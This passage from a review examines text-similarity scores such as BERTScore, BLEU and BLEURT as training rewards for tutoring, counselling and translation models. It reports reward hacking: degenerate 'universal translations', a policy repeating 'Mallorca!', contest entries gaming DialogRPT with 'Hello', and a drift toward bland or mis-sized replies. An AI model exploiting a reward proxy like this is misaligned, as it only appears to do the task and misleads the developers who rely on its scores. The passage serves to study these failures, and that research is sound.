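If b were 0.6, the example's score of 0.806 would become 0.515, and a reply that was only as close to the reference as a random sentence would score about 0. Rescaling keeps replies in the same order but multiplies the differences between their scores by 1/(1 − b), here 2.5, so a KL penalty of fixed weight has less influence in training.

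### How word matching differs

Older scores compare the words themselves. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's N-word sequences that also occur in the generated text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines ROUGE-L as the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. If the generated text is "Use sixths" and the reference is "Use twelfths here", ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both one third, because only "Use" matches.

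BLEU starts from the generated text. It computes p_n, the share of the generated n-word sequences that occur in the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4, and combines them:

BLEU = BP × exp( Σ w_n ln p_n )

The weights w_n are normally equal. BP is a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the generated text is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the generated text. In the example, p₁ is 0.5, but p₂ is zero because "Use sixths" doesn't occur in the reference. The whole score is therefore zero unless the program smooths the counts, and even then the brevity penalty would reduce it by 39 per cent. METEOR is more flexible because it also matches word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases. It would match "using" with "use", but not "sixths" with "twelfths", because they aren't synonyms.

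All three scores therefore treat "Use sixths" much like "Use bananas". For example, Zhang and colleagues show that when the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both wrongly score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore reduces this problem but creates another, because related words can have similar embeddings even when one can't replace the other. The embedding of "fifths" is probably also close to that of "twelfths", since the words occur in similar contexts, but fifths are useless for this sum.

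### Agreement with human ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. The main test used 149 translation systems from a 2018 contest, covering 14 combinations of language and direction, with human ratings for each system as a whole and for individual sentences.

The sentence ratings matter more for reward training, because a policy receives a score for each reply rather than an average over thousands. Zhang and colleagues used the Kendall correlation, which takes the number of pairs of translations that a score orders as people did, subtracts the number it orders the other way, and divides by the total. BERTScore reached 0.550 and BLEU 0.415 from German into English, compared with 0.404 and 0.233 from Czech. Over all seven languages translated into English, BERTScore was consistently better, but it still ordered roughly 22 to 37 per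 cent of pairs differently from people, against 29 to 43 per cent for BLEU.

Ratings of whole systems are easier to match because errors on individual sentences average out. In six of the seven languages, BLEU already had correlations of at least 0.97 with these ratings, and BERTScore at least 0.988. In Turkish, the correlations were 0.657 for BLEU and 0.499 for BERTScore, though only five systems took part.

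With captions, the choice between precision, recall and F1 made a large difference. Across twelve systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. The correlation was 0.322 for F1, −0.105 for precision and close to zero for BLEU. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation but say that no version is best everywhere, so a developer using BERTScore for tutoring would have to check which version agrees with teachers.

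Later comparisons were less favourable. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, report that a large study of translation scores that year ranked BERTScore in the middle, above BLEU but below COMET, a network trained on human ratings.

### One reference reply among many good ones

Good replies in a conversation need not have anything in common, whereas correct translations of a sentence must have the same meaning. When the pupil arrives at 3/7, one teacher asks about cutting cakes into equal slices, another asks what both fractions would look like in twelfths, and a third asks whether 3/7 is more or less than a half. All three questions help, but the dataset contains only the reply one teacher happened to give.

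The policy can't see that reply when it writes its own. If the possible references have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, given the pupil's message, the best it can do is choose the reply y with the highest average score:

average score of y = Σ p_k × score(y, reference k)

Suppose the three teachers' replies are equally likely. The policy can write a specific question about cakes, or it can write "Good try! Can you look at that again?", which has a little in common with all three. With invented scores:

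| Generated reply | Cakes | Twelfths | Compared with a half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question about cakes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.717 |
| Bland encouragement | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

The bland reply has the highest average score, although it is not the best match for any teacher. A policy that varied its replies, asking each specific question a third of the time, would still average 0.717, because it would score 0.95 when it matched the teacher and 0.60 otherwise.

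Supervised fine-tuning on the same data preserves the variety in the teachers' replies, whereas an unrestrained similarity reward replaces it with one compromise. Fine-tuning maximises the average log-probability of those replies, which is highest when the model gives each of the three questions a probability of one third.

A KL penalty limits this change. Suppose the reference model gives each specific question a probability of 0.3 and the bland reply 0.1. The best penalised policy reweights these probabilities by e^(r/β), so the bland reply's probability rises to only 0.13 when β is 0.1, but to 0.76 when β is 0.01.

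The outcome depends on the assumed scores and probabilities. If the bland reply scored 0.70 against each reference, the specific question would score higher on average. It would also score higher if the probability p that the teacher asks about cakes were above 0.43, because 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) would then exceed the bland reply's 0.75. When a pupil asks how many twelfths make a third, the teacher has few possible replies, so a specific answer is also the safest one. BERTScore therefore favours bland replies most when the teacher could reply in many different ways. Idf weighting might reduce this effect, because it gives less weight to common words, which make up most of a bland reply.

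More references would help too. If the dataset held all three teachers' replies and the program counted only the closest, the question about cakes would score 0.95 and the encouragement 0.75. Zhang and colleagues scored captions this way, with about five references for each image. Datasets of real lessons rarely include several references, because the teacher gives only one reply to each pupil message.

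### Errors that barely lower the score

A similarity reward can also go wrong when the reference reply is the only good one, because each token contributes only a small part of the average. When a pupil is checking a sum, the token that gives the answer may be the only one that matters. Yet in a forty-token reply that otherwise matches the reference perfectly, replacing "seven" with a wrong number whose cosine similarity to "seven" is 0.9 lowers precision and recall by only 0.1/40, or 0.0025, apart from any effect on the neighbouring embeddings.

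Researchers have measured how serious this is with two kinds of test. In the first, they damage a good text and check whether its score falls. In the second, they check whether a damaged text still scores higher than a good text that is worded differently. BERTScore does well on the first and much less well on the second.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran the first kind of test. They took human translations and summaries, added one type of error at a time in increasing amounts, and scored the results against other people's versions. A score passed if its average fell as the errors increased. They negated sentences, swapped names, nouns or verbs within a text, reordered sentences, and repeated the last four words up to thirty times. BERTScore is not among the scores they list as failing any of these tests. This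 is somewhat reassuring about negation, because earlier studies had found that BERT often makes the same predictions with or without the word "not". But even a very small fall in the average counts as a pass.

BERTScore failed to detect missing text when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. As they removed more text, recall fell but precision rose, and F1 didn't fall. They suggest that different people's summaries of an article overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so the remaining text matched better on average. The same trade-off appears in the earlier example, where shortening "Use sixths" to "Use" raises precision from 0.85 to 0.90, if the embeddings stay the same, and lowers recall to 0.667. F1 falls to 0.766 in that example, but in the summaries the gain in precision offset the loss in recall. BERTScore did detect missing text in single-sentence translations,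 which were nearly identical to their references.

Recall has the opposite weakness, because adding tokens gives each reference token more chances of a good match. When He and colleagues submitted the whole news article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, which lowered F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. Training a policy on recall alone would therefore reward long replies that contain every word the teacher might have used.

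He and colleagues also wrote a program that deleted or replaced tokens one at a time, always choosing the change that kept BERTScore highest. Some harmful changes slightly raised the score. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised it by 0.28 per cent, and changing "He" to "They" raised it by 0.17 per cent. When they applied similar changes across the whole dataset, the score usually fell, so these weaknesses are specific to particular sentences. They could still matter in training, which also samples many wordings and reinforces those that score well.

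Zhang and colleagues ran a test of the second kind with swapped roles. They used 667 pairs of questions made by exchanging words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Some pairs still meant the same and others didn't. The researchers measured how often a score ranked a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685, BLEU 0.527 and ROUGE-L 0.536. BERTScore still ranked the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of comparisons. A BERT classifier trained on examples of such swaps reached 0.831, so a network can learn to detect more of these differences in meaning.

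Hanna and Bojar supplied the most direct evidence. In their first experiment, each German sentence had two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and BERTScore succeeded if it ranked the other above every wrong one. For example, when the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", "You're crazy, right?" was correct and "You're crazy, or?" was wrong. BERTScore succeeded in 75.5 per cent of cases, against 36.2 per cent for BLEU. It always succeeded with ambiguous words, where a mistake usually produces an obviously different word. Its success rate was only 42.9 per cent with function words and 40 per cent with punctuation, though some of these categories contained very few sentences.

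Their second experiment changed which correct text served as the reference. Each machine translation contained errors and came with two correct versions: an independent translation and an edited copy of the machine's own output. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore gave the edited copy a higher score than the faulty original in at least 97 per cent of cases for every type of error. With the edited copy as the reference, the faulty original closely matched the reference, while the independent translation used different words. BERTScore gave the independent translation the higher score in only 44 to 50 per cent of cases for every type of error except untranslated words, where the figure was 73 per cent. Random guessing would be right in 50 per cent of cases. BLEU did worse than BERTScore, giving the independent translation the higher score in less than 13 per cent of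 cases.

In a tutoring dataset, the reference might be "The answer is five sixths". The policy could write "The answer is five sevenths", which is wrong, or "You get 5/6", which is right. Hanna and Bojar's results suggest that the wrong answer would often score higher.

They also scored English learners' sentences against versions corrected by other people. Sentences with more errors scored lower, but the differences were small. Sentences with one error averaged 0.841 and their fully corrected versions 0.850. For sentences with five errors, the averages were 0.812 and 0.821. Two independent correct translations in the second experiment averaged only 0.587 against each other. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a change of wording can lower the score far more than five grammatical errors do.

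Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing several outputs of one system. Reward training, especially with GRPO, almost always compares outputs of one policy.

### What happened when translation models trained on the scores

Tests on fixed texts can't show what a model will find when it searches for high scores. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, let translation models search. They first trained small models by imitation and then continued with minimum risk training, which is closely related to the policy gradient. For each source sentence x, the model proposed twelve candidate translations, and training minimised

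risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, reference)

where Δ is large when the score is low. Training therefore moved probability towards the candidates that scored best. The basic version had no KL penalty.

They compared six scores in six translation directions. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to predict human ratings of translations. When it was the reward for English-to-German translation, the BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent, but BLEU fell to zero and the other scores dropped sharply. The model had learnt to produce clumsy German sentences praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, whatever the source text was about. One sentence appeared 689 times among some 3,000 test translations, and a close variant 386 times. The hotel sentence scored 0.834 on BLEURT against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.869 against "123".

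Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations, because they score highly against any reference. They trace this one to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The translation model could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT, trained on related data, gave them high scores. Training on BLEURT stayed stable in the three directions into English.

BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability another language model assigns to it, failed in a different way. A model trained on it to translate German into English produced "Mallorca!" over and over. COMET, which also learns from human ratings, stayed stable as a reward, so training a metric on ratings doesn't always lead to collapse. On the English–German task, the COMET score rose by 13 per cent and BLEU fell by 15 per cent. The fall in BLEU may mean only that the model used different words.

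Training on BERTScore was stable too, and raised BERTScore by 0.69 per cent, BLEU by 0.70 per cent and COMET by 4.6 per cent. This is probably because BERTScore compares texts token by token, so the words in a sentence about a hotel match poorly with those in a reference about sunshine. BLEURT's network turns the two texts directly into a number, which need not depend on every word. The result is only modest evidence that BERTScore is safe, because the score peaked after 100 training steps, when the model had barely changed, compared with 5,750 steps for BLEURT.

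In translation, the model also had little opportunity to produce safe, generic output, since the source sentence largely determines the reference. The bland reply in the tutoring example resembles a milder universal translation because it matches no reference well but scores acceptably against all of them.

Adding BERTScore to BLEURT prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the translations by their entropy, which would be 11.55 if all 3,003 were different. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58. Adding either BERTScore or COMET raised this to 11.55, the same as the human translations. Mixing the imitation objective back into training also worked, and worked best with 40 to 60 per cent of the weight on imitation. These remedies depend on the scores having different flaws. Yan and colleagues judged success mainly by other automatic scores, and they acknowledge that they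 would have missed a weakness shared by all the scores.

### Similarity as a reward for open-ended answers

Experience of this kind convinced many researchers that similarity scores were unsuitable rewards for general assistants. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) challenged that view using BLEU, the crudest of the common scores.

One study used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Large language models wrote the reference answers. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer people preferred more than 72 per cent of the time. With references from five models, this rose to 74.2 per cent. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU with the single reference, so BERTScore's advantage in translation did not carry over. A strong reward model with 8 billion parameters reached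 76.7 per cent. For one with 27 billion parameters, the paper gives both 75.6 and 77.6 per cent.

For comparison, always choosing the longer answer would have been right 65.1 per cent of the time. Agreement also depended heavily on the quality of the references. It fell to 60.9 per cent when a model with only half a billion parameters wrote them. It was 69.5 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, probably because Gemini's answers were 4.5 times as long as the ones being compared.

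Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using BLEU as the reward. They chose the prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they also trained the same models by imitation and with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU reward |
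|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, where plain imitation did best. Random rewards brought the larger Qwen model only to 35.3 and lowered the smaller one to 25.8, so the gains depended on what BLEU measured. Human evaluators rated the BLEU-trained models' answers about as highly as those from reward-model training, and Chang and colleagues found them better grounded in fact. BLEU is also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model.

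This is good evidence that training on similarity doesn't have to ruin a modern model's writing. An instruction often determines much of the answer. For example, when a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, the better answer had the same figure, 6.1 billion, and the same language labels as the reference. Several strong models are likely to agree on such details, so a matching phrase is a sign of a correct answer.

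A tutor's next question has much less of this common content, and two results are reasons for caution about using BLEU in tutoring. BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look different, as 1/2 and 0.5 do. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn questions, the larger Qwen model scored 70.8 with the BLEU reward and 76.8 with the reward model, a much wider gap than on the other three tests. The smaller Qwen model also scored lower with BLEU, at 64.5 against 67.8, while the two Llama models scored almost the same with either reward.

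Developers could use the same method by asking several strong models to write replies to each pupil's message. The specific question about cakes would then be more likely to match one of them. But with several references, BLEU counts a phrase as a match if it appears in any reference, so a reply could also score well by joining parts of different hints. The policy would also learn to teach as those models do, which helps pupils only if the models already teach well.

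## Three dialogue systems trained on text-similarity rewards

In 2022 and 2023, three research groups used text-similarity rewards to train models for English lessons, counselling and small talk. The models were GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by today's standards, and each episode was a single reply. A developer building a tutor or counsellor today would start from a far larger assistant that has already had preference training. By 2023, a good prompt to a general assistant scored higher on teaching replies than most of the models that researchers had trained for the purpose. The three groups' experiments are still useful evidence about the rewards, because their scores, sample replies and human ratings often disagree.

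### English lessons with BERTScore as the only reward

In *Enhancing Educational Dialogues* (2023), Huber, Niklaus and Handschuh trained two models to write a teacher's next message in an online English lesson. They entered one in a contest that Tack, Kochmar and colleagues organised and described in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (2023). The training data was 2,747 extracts from real chatroom lessons, each followed by the teacher's reply. The licence for the lessons limited each extract to 100 tokens, so the models received only the last few messages. In one extract, the student completes the phrase "plug it in". The teacher then praises the answer and asks what you need to do when the battery is full. Many other questions would have worked as well, and the earlier messages give little sign that this one comes next.

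The two models were T5-base, a text-to-text model with 220 million parameters, and a GPT-2 with 124 million. Huber and colleagues trained both with NLPO, the masked variant of PPO, and describe no supervised fine-tuning on the lessons beforehand. Leaving out that step is risky because the KL penalty then holds the policy close to a model that doesn't yet write like a teacher. On two other tasks where the starting model performed badly, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that reward training with the penalty produced policies that only repeated parts of the input. Using a supervised model as the reference reduced the problem.

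The contest ranked entries by BERTScore and by DialogRPT, a set of networks that rate a reply using only the preceding conversation. One DialogRPT score, "updown", estimates how likely a reply is to get upvotes, and two others estimate whether it is relevant and whether a person wrote it. Huber and colleagues wanted training to have the same goal as the contest's evaluation, so they chose one of its metrics, BERTScore F1, as the reward. They rejected updown because it looked prone to reward hacking. The other two DialogRPT scores were above 0.95 early in training, which left little to gain, and an average of all the metrics performed badly.

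The contest results confirmed their suspicion of updown. Another team found that answering every prompt with "Hello" gave the best updown result, and a third team raised its updown score from 0.40 to 0.52 by putting the label "teacher:" in front of otherwise identical GPT-4 replies. On the combined DialogRPT score, eight of the ten entries beat the teachers' real replies. "Hello" also gave the best BERTScore precision, so only the recall half of F1 prevented the same trick from working on BERTScore F1.

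The table gives Huber and colleagues' own results on the contest's test set.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Updown | Relevance | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| T5, trained | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2, trained | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

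GPT-2's F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.71, almost entirely because its precision improved. T5's F1 stayed at 0.70 because its recall fell nearly as much as its precision rose. Short, safe replies would produce this pattern, because shortening a reply can raise precision while lowering recall. In the five sample replies that Huber and colleagues print, the trained T5 wrote "yes!", "ok?" and "OK!" where the real teachers went on to ask specific questions about vocabulary or grammar.

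Training may not be the only cause of the short replies. The published settings for T5 required at least twenty tokens per reply during training, so the samples must come from different settings. Still, the reward can shorten text. When Ramamurthy and colleagues trained T5-base to translate English into German with PPO and BERTScore as the reward, the average translation in one dataset shrank from 18.7 to 11.6 tokens. BERTScore on the test set also fell, from 0.870 to 0.839. The average length was 19.1 tokens when the reward was a version of BLEU.

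As Huber and colleagues emphasise, their model had high absolute scores on the metrics it hadn't trained on, but all three DialogRPT scores fell in both models during training. The fall is weak evidence that the replies got worse, since DialogRPT is such a poor measure of teaching, but it doesn't support the idea that training on BERTScore improved replies in general.

The sample replies are more worrying than the scores. The trained GPT-2 often wrote a student's message instead of a teacher's. One reply was only the word "teacher" on three separate lines, and another was three "student:" labels, each followed by dots. These replies would be useless to a student, yet Huber and colleagues note that such labels did little harm to the metrics. The reward couldn't discourage wrong labels in T5's replies because the program removed them before calculating it. The program left them in for GPT-2,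 which kept producing them. Ending the prompt with "teacher:" made the models write a teacher's reply first, but the researchers didn't do this in the evaluation because they didn't want to modify the task.

Reward training may not have caused the labels. The lessons use them to mark each speaker, and the untrained T5 also began three of its five sample replies with "student:". Training may have failed to remove a tendency to continue the transcript. There are no samples from the untrained GPT-2, so its strings of empty labels could be language drift or could have been there from the start.

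The results also do not show that reward training was better than imitation, because the tables compare the trained models only with untrained ones. A GPT-2 trained to reproduce the same teachers' replies might have improved just as much. Two supervised models in the contest allow a rough comparison. DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, scored 0.64 on BERTScore F1, and a model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.71. But the models differ in size, and possibly in how they were scored, so the effect of the reward cannot be isolated.

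### How the teaching model compared with prompted assistants

T5 finished seventh of ten entries. Tack and colleagues list it as "Untrained" with an F1 of 0.67, while Huber and colleagues report 0.70. Neither group explains the difference, so the model's exact score is uncertain. GPT-2 has no official rank because the researchers trained it after the contest ended.

The winner, NAISTeacher, involved no training. It prompted GPT-3.5 with instructions and examples of good teaching, generated several candidate replies, and used DialogRPT to choose one. Its BERTScore F1 was 0.71, the same as that of the GPT-2 model trained to maximise that score. A prompted GPT-3 model, which the organisers rank second, also scored 0.71.

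Only the top three entries went on to human evaluation, so Huber and colleagues' models have no human ratings. Tack and colleagues recruited 298 people who worked in education and showed them pairs of replies to the same extract. The raters chose which reply a teacher was more likely to have said, which showed better understanding of the student, and which would help the student more. NAISTeacher came first on all three questions, and all three entries ranked above the teachers' real replies.

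These ratings undermine the case for a similarity reward. A policy with a perfect BERTScore would reproduce the teacher's message, which the raters thought was worse than what a prompted assistant wrote. Some said the teachers' typos and missing capitals looked unprofessional. That may have nothing to do with how well the teachers taught, and the test didn't measure student learning. A polished reply also isn't always more helpful. NAISTeacher's developers noticed that DialogRPT often ranked a complete answer above a reply that let the student work it out.

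Tack and colleagues concluded that the existing automatic metrics couldn't reward teaching skill. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest in which teams assessed the teaching ability of AI tutors instead of generating replies to match a teacher's.

### Counselling with a four-part reward

A reward with several parts might stop a policy from exploiting the weaknesses of any one of them. In *Response-act Guided Reinforced Dialogue Generation for Mental Health Counseling*, Srivastava, Pandey and colleagues (2023) used such a reward to build a model called READER. Their data came from HOPE, a collection of about 12,900 utterances transcribed from 212 counselling sessions on a public video site. Each utterance is labelled with one of twelve dialogue acts, which describe what the speaker is doing,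 such as asking for information, giving an opinion or greeting someone.

READER is GPT-2 with an added component that predicts the dialogue act of the next utterance. This lets the training favour, for example, a question where the conversation calls for one. Srivastava and colleagues trained it with PPO on

reward = 0.5 × ROUGE + 0.15 × BERTScore + 0.15 × dialogue-act score − 0.2 × relative entropy

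Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, is measured here between the policy and the reference model. A separate classifier produces the dialogue-act score, which is meant to favour replies that perform the predicted act. This part of the reward was noisy, because the classifier agreed with the human labels only 55 per cent of the time and READER predicted the next act correctly 49 per cent of the time.

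The deduction for relative entropy may have been very small. In an appendix, Srivastava and colleagues say they divided the relative entropy by 1,000 when computing the reward. If the weight of 0.2 applies to the result, the reward for a policy 10 nats from the reference model would fall by only 0.002. They also describe a second penalty on relative entropy without giving its weight, so it is hard to know how strongly training kept the policy close to the reference model.

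A more basic uncertainty is which text READER was rewarded for resembling. Srivastava and colleagues write in one place that they computed ROUGE and BERTScore between READER's output and the reference model's output. Elsewhere they warn that a model might copy the reference text to maximise ROUGE, which suggests that they compared READER's output with the human reply in the dataset. If they used the reference model's output, half or more of the reward would only have discouraged READER from moving away from that model, and would not have measured whether it talked like a counsellor. The human reply seems more likely, because READER's similarity to human replies increased, but the experiment can't be interpreted with confidence without knowing which was used.

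The table shows the main results on the HOPE test set. DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on conversations, was the strongest baseline on most metrics. The paper's text swaps the METEOR and BERTScore figures, so the ones here come from the paper's table.

| Model | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, supervised | 14.98 | 0.7445 | 0.1754 |
| DialoGPT | 15.72 | 0.7603 | 0.2021 |
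| READER without act prediction | 15.78 | 0.7628 | 0.2039 |
| READER | 16.15 | 0.7666 | 0.2103 |

READER's BERTScore was 0.0063 higher than DialoGPT's, a gain of 0.8 per cent. Removing the component that predicts dialogue acts eliminated about 60 per cent of this gain and left READER's ROUGE-1 score close to DialoGPT's. The gain was larger over supervised GPT-2, which is the closer comparison because READER was built on GPT-2. But READER also received the dialogue-act label of each earlier utterance, which may have helped it regardless of the reward.

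The reward included both ROUGE and BERTScore, so higher scores on them mainly show that training succeeded in optimising the reward. METEOR is the only metric in the table that READER wasn't trained on. READER scored 4 per cent higher than DialoGPT on it, but METEOR also measures similarity to the human reply and shares many of ROUGE's weaknesses.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried five smaller combinations of the reward terms. All five scored lower than the full reward, with ROUGE-1 between 14.65 and 15.57 and BERTScore between 0.7527 and 0.7609. Four of the five did worse than DialoGPT on BERTScore. It is unclear which term mattered most, because the table's labels could refer either to the terms the researchers kept or to the ones they removed.

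Srivastava and colleagues describe single-metric rewards more clearly, though they give no figures. With ROUGE-1 alone, training was highly prone to collapse and the model repeated similar phrases. With BERTScore alone, the model became unstable and wrote replies of arbitrary length, often far too long. The opposite happened to T5 in the teaching experiment. The two groups may have used different versions of BERTScore. Huber and colleagues used F1, but Srivastava and colleagues don't specify theirs. If they used recall, which favours long replies, that would explain the result.

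Even with the full reward, READER's replies were much longer than the human ones. On average, they contained 43.9 per cent of the words in the reference reply, but only 12.8 per cent of their own words appeared in it. Since both percentages count the same matching words, READER's replies must have been roughly 3.4 times as long as the references. The ratio for DialoGPT is about 3.3, so PPO probably didn't cause the extra length, but a reward made largely of similarity scores didn't correct it.

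### What people thought of the counselling replies

Ten linguists rated replies to fifty randomly chosen extracts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | READER | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.85 | 2.70 | 2.11 |
| Consistency | 3.05 | 3.00 | 2.42 |
| Fluency | 3.05 | 3.01 | 2.90 |
| Coherence | 2.95 | 2.44 | 2.30 |

READER scored highest on every measure, with a substantial lead in coherence. It led GPT-2 by only 0.05 on consistency and 0.04 on fluency, and with fifty extracts those differences may be due to chance. No average was much above the middle of the scale.

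DialoGPT had higher BERTScore, METEOR and ROUGE-1 scores than GPT-2, but the linguists rated it lower on all four of their criteria, by 0.59 in relevance. A reward based on these metrics would therefore have favoured the model that the linguists rated lower. They still rated READER above GPT-2, so its reward was evidently not harmful overall, but the ratings don't show that greater similarity was the reason for the improvement.

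None of this is evidence about counselling, because the raters were language experts with no stated clinical training, and they judged isolated replies by qualities that apply to any conversation. READER also learnt to write both the client's and the therapist's sides of the session, and in one of its two published samples it writes as an anxious client describing their symptoms. Srivastava and colleagues mention a trial with a mental health company but withhold the results, citing company privacy, and say they never intend to remove people from the process.

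Srivastava and colleagues also tested the method on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. BERTScore rose from 0.6615 with DialoGPT to 0.7295 with READER, more than ten times the gain on HOPE, but ROUGE-1 rose only from 24.14 with GPT-2 to 24.18 with READER. They interpret these results as a sign of richer meaning. The results could equally mean that the policy had learned wording that BERTScore scores too highly, and there were no human ratings on Switchboard to help distinguish between the two explanations.

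### Small talk with METEOR and an intent score

Ramamurthy and colleagues ran the best-controlled of the three experiments. They compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning on DailyDialog, a collection of written everyday conversations, and had people rate every version of the model. GPT-2 received up to five previous utterances and wrote the next one. The experiment used 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 for testing.

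When training started directly from GPT-2, the reward was

reward = 0.25 × METEOR + 0.75 × intent match

METEOR measured word overlap with the human reply. For intent match, a classifier sorted replies into types such as informing, asking and directing, and a reply received this part of the reward if its type matched that of the human reply. This is a sensible addition for conversation, because two good replies may share few words but both be questions. But it still relies on a single human reply, so a good question receives no intent reward if the person happened to make a statement.

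The table gives the scores and the average human ratings out of 5. Word variety is the share of distinct words within passages of fixed length.

| Training | METEOR | Intent match | BERTScore | Word variety | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.191 | 0.427 | 0.854 | 0.608 | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| Supervised | 0.186 | 0.437 | 0.855 | 0.635 | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| PPO | 0.221 | 0.474 | 0.861 | 0.581 | 4.18 | 3.32 |
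| NLPO | 0.221 | 0.490 | 0.860 | 0.568 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.198 | 0.455 | 0.857 | 0.626 | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.205 | 0.454 | 0.858 | 0.624 | 4.13 | 3.58 |

Reward training on its own gave the highest METEOR and intent scores. It also slightly raised BERTScore, which wasn't part of the reward. Ramamurthy and colleagues count DailyDialog among the tasks where reward training beat supervised training in both automatic and human evaluation. They also note that it was the only task where starting with supervised training made the final policy worse, which they attribute to the supervised model's poor performance. The supervised model scored lower on METEOR than GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

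The human ratings support reward training less strongly than this summary suggests. Raters scored PPO and NLPO each 0.22 points higher than supervised training on coherence, but 0.27 and 0.24 points lower on quality, and all four differences were statistically significant. Quality meant how well the reply suited its context, which is arguably closer to the target behaviour than coherence is. Supervised training followed by NLPO looks like the best compromise. It was significantly more coherent than supervised training alone and had practically the same quality, though its automatic scores were lower than those of reward training alone.

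These differences should be treated with caution because each version had only 100 replies, with three ratings each, and the raters agreed weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.11 to 0.25.

The drop in word variety is consistent with the blander wording that similarity rewards can encourage. Variety fell from 0.608 in the untrained model to 0.581 with PPO and 0.568 with NLPO, while supervised training raised it. The average length of replies barely changed, so shorter text alone doesn't explain the drop. NLPO's sample replies also fit the idea that its wording became blander. When the other speaker suggested lamb kebabs, it answered "well I like that", and when a shop assistant described a radio in detail, it said it "had no idea when it was, and didn't care". But three samples are weak evidence, and the second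 reply is more incoherent than bland.

Ramamurthy and colleagues judged that DailyDialog was not easily open to reward hacking, unlike the film-review task and a task that involved writing a sentence from a list of words. The higher coherence ratings support this judgement, because an obvious exploit, such as repeating likely words, would have lowered coherence. But the policy had little opportunity to find an exploit, because training stopped after 100 rounds (roughly 7,000 replies if each reported step was one token) and a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved. Later work on the same dataset did find overoptimisation.

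On two of the five tasks that Ramamurthy and colleagues had people rate, including DailyDialog, adding PPO after supervised training raised the automatic scores but not the human ratings. They suggest that such gaps could come from reward hacking that people notice but automatic metrics don't detect. On DailyDialog, the loss of quality was only 0.11 points and was not statistically significant, so it may equally be noise.

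## Rewards that measure the target behaviour more directly

A tutor can ask a good question that shares few words with the teacher's reference reply and so gets a low similarity score. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that don't need a reference reply. They have used classifiers that check a reply's content, models that predict which reply people would prefer, language models that apply written criteria, and the outcomes of whole conversations.

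### Checking content with a classifier

Systems that book taxis or restaurants often settle what to say before they settle how to say it. One module chooses the content, such as a request for the taxi's departure point, and another puts it into words. Ohashi and Higashinaka (2022), in *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the second module when a listener could recover the chosen content from its sentence. The listener was a neural network that labels sentences with intents and details. Their method, ANTOR, scored each sentence by

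score = F1(intended items, recovered items) × average idf of the correctly recovered items

Suppose the system is trying to convey a restaurant's name, price and postcode, and the listener recovers the name and price but reports the postcode as a street. Precision and recall are both two-thirds, so F1 is 0.67. The idf factor keeps greetings and other common items from dominating the reward.

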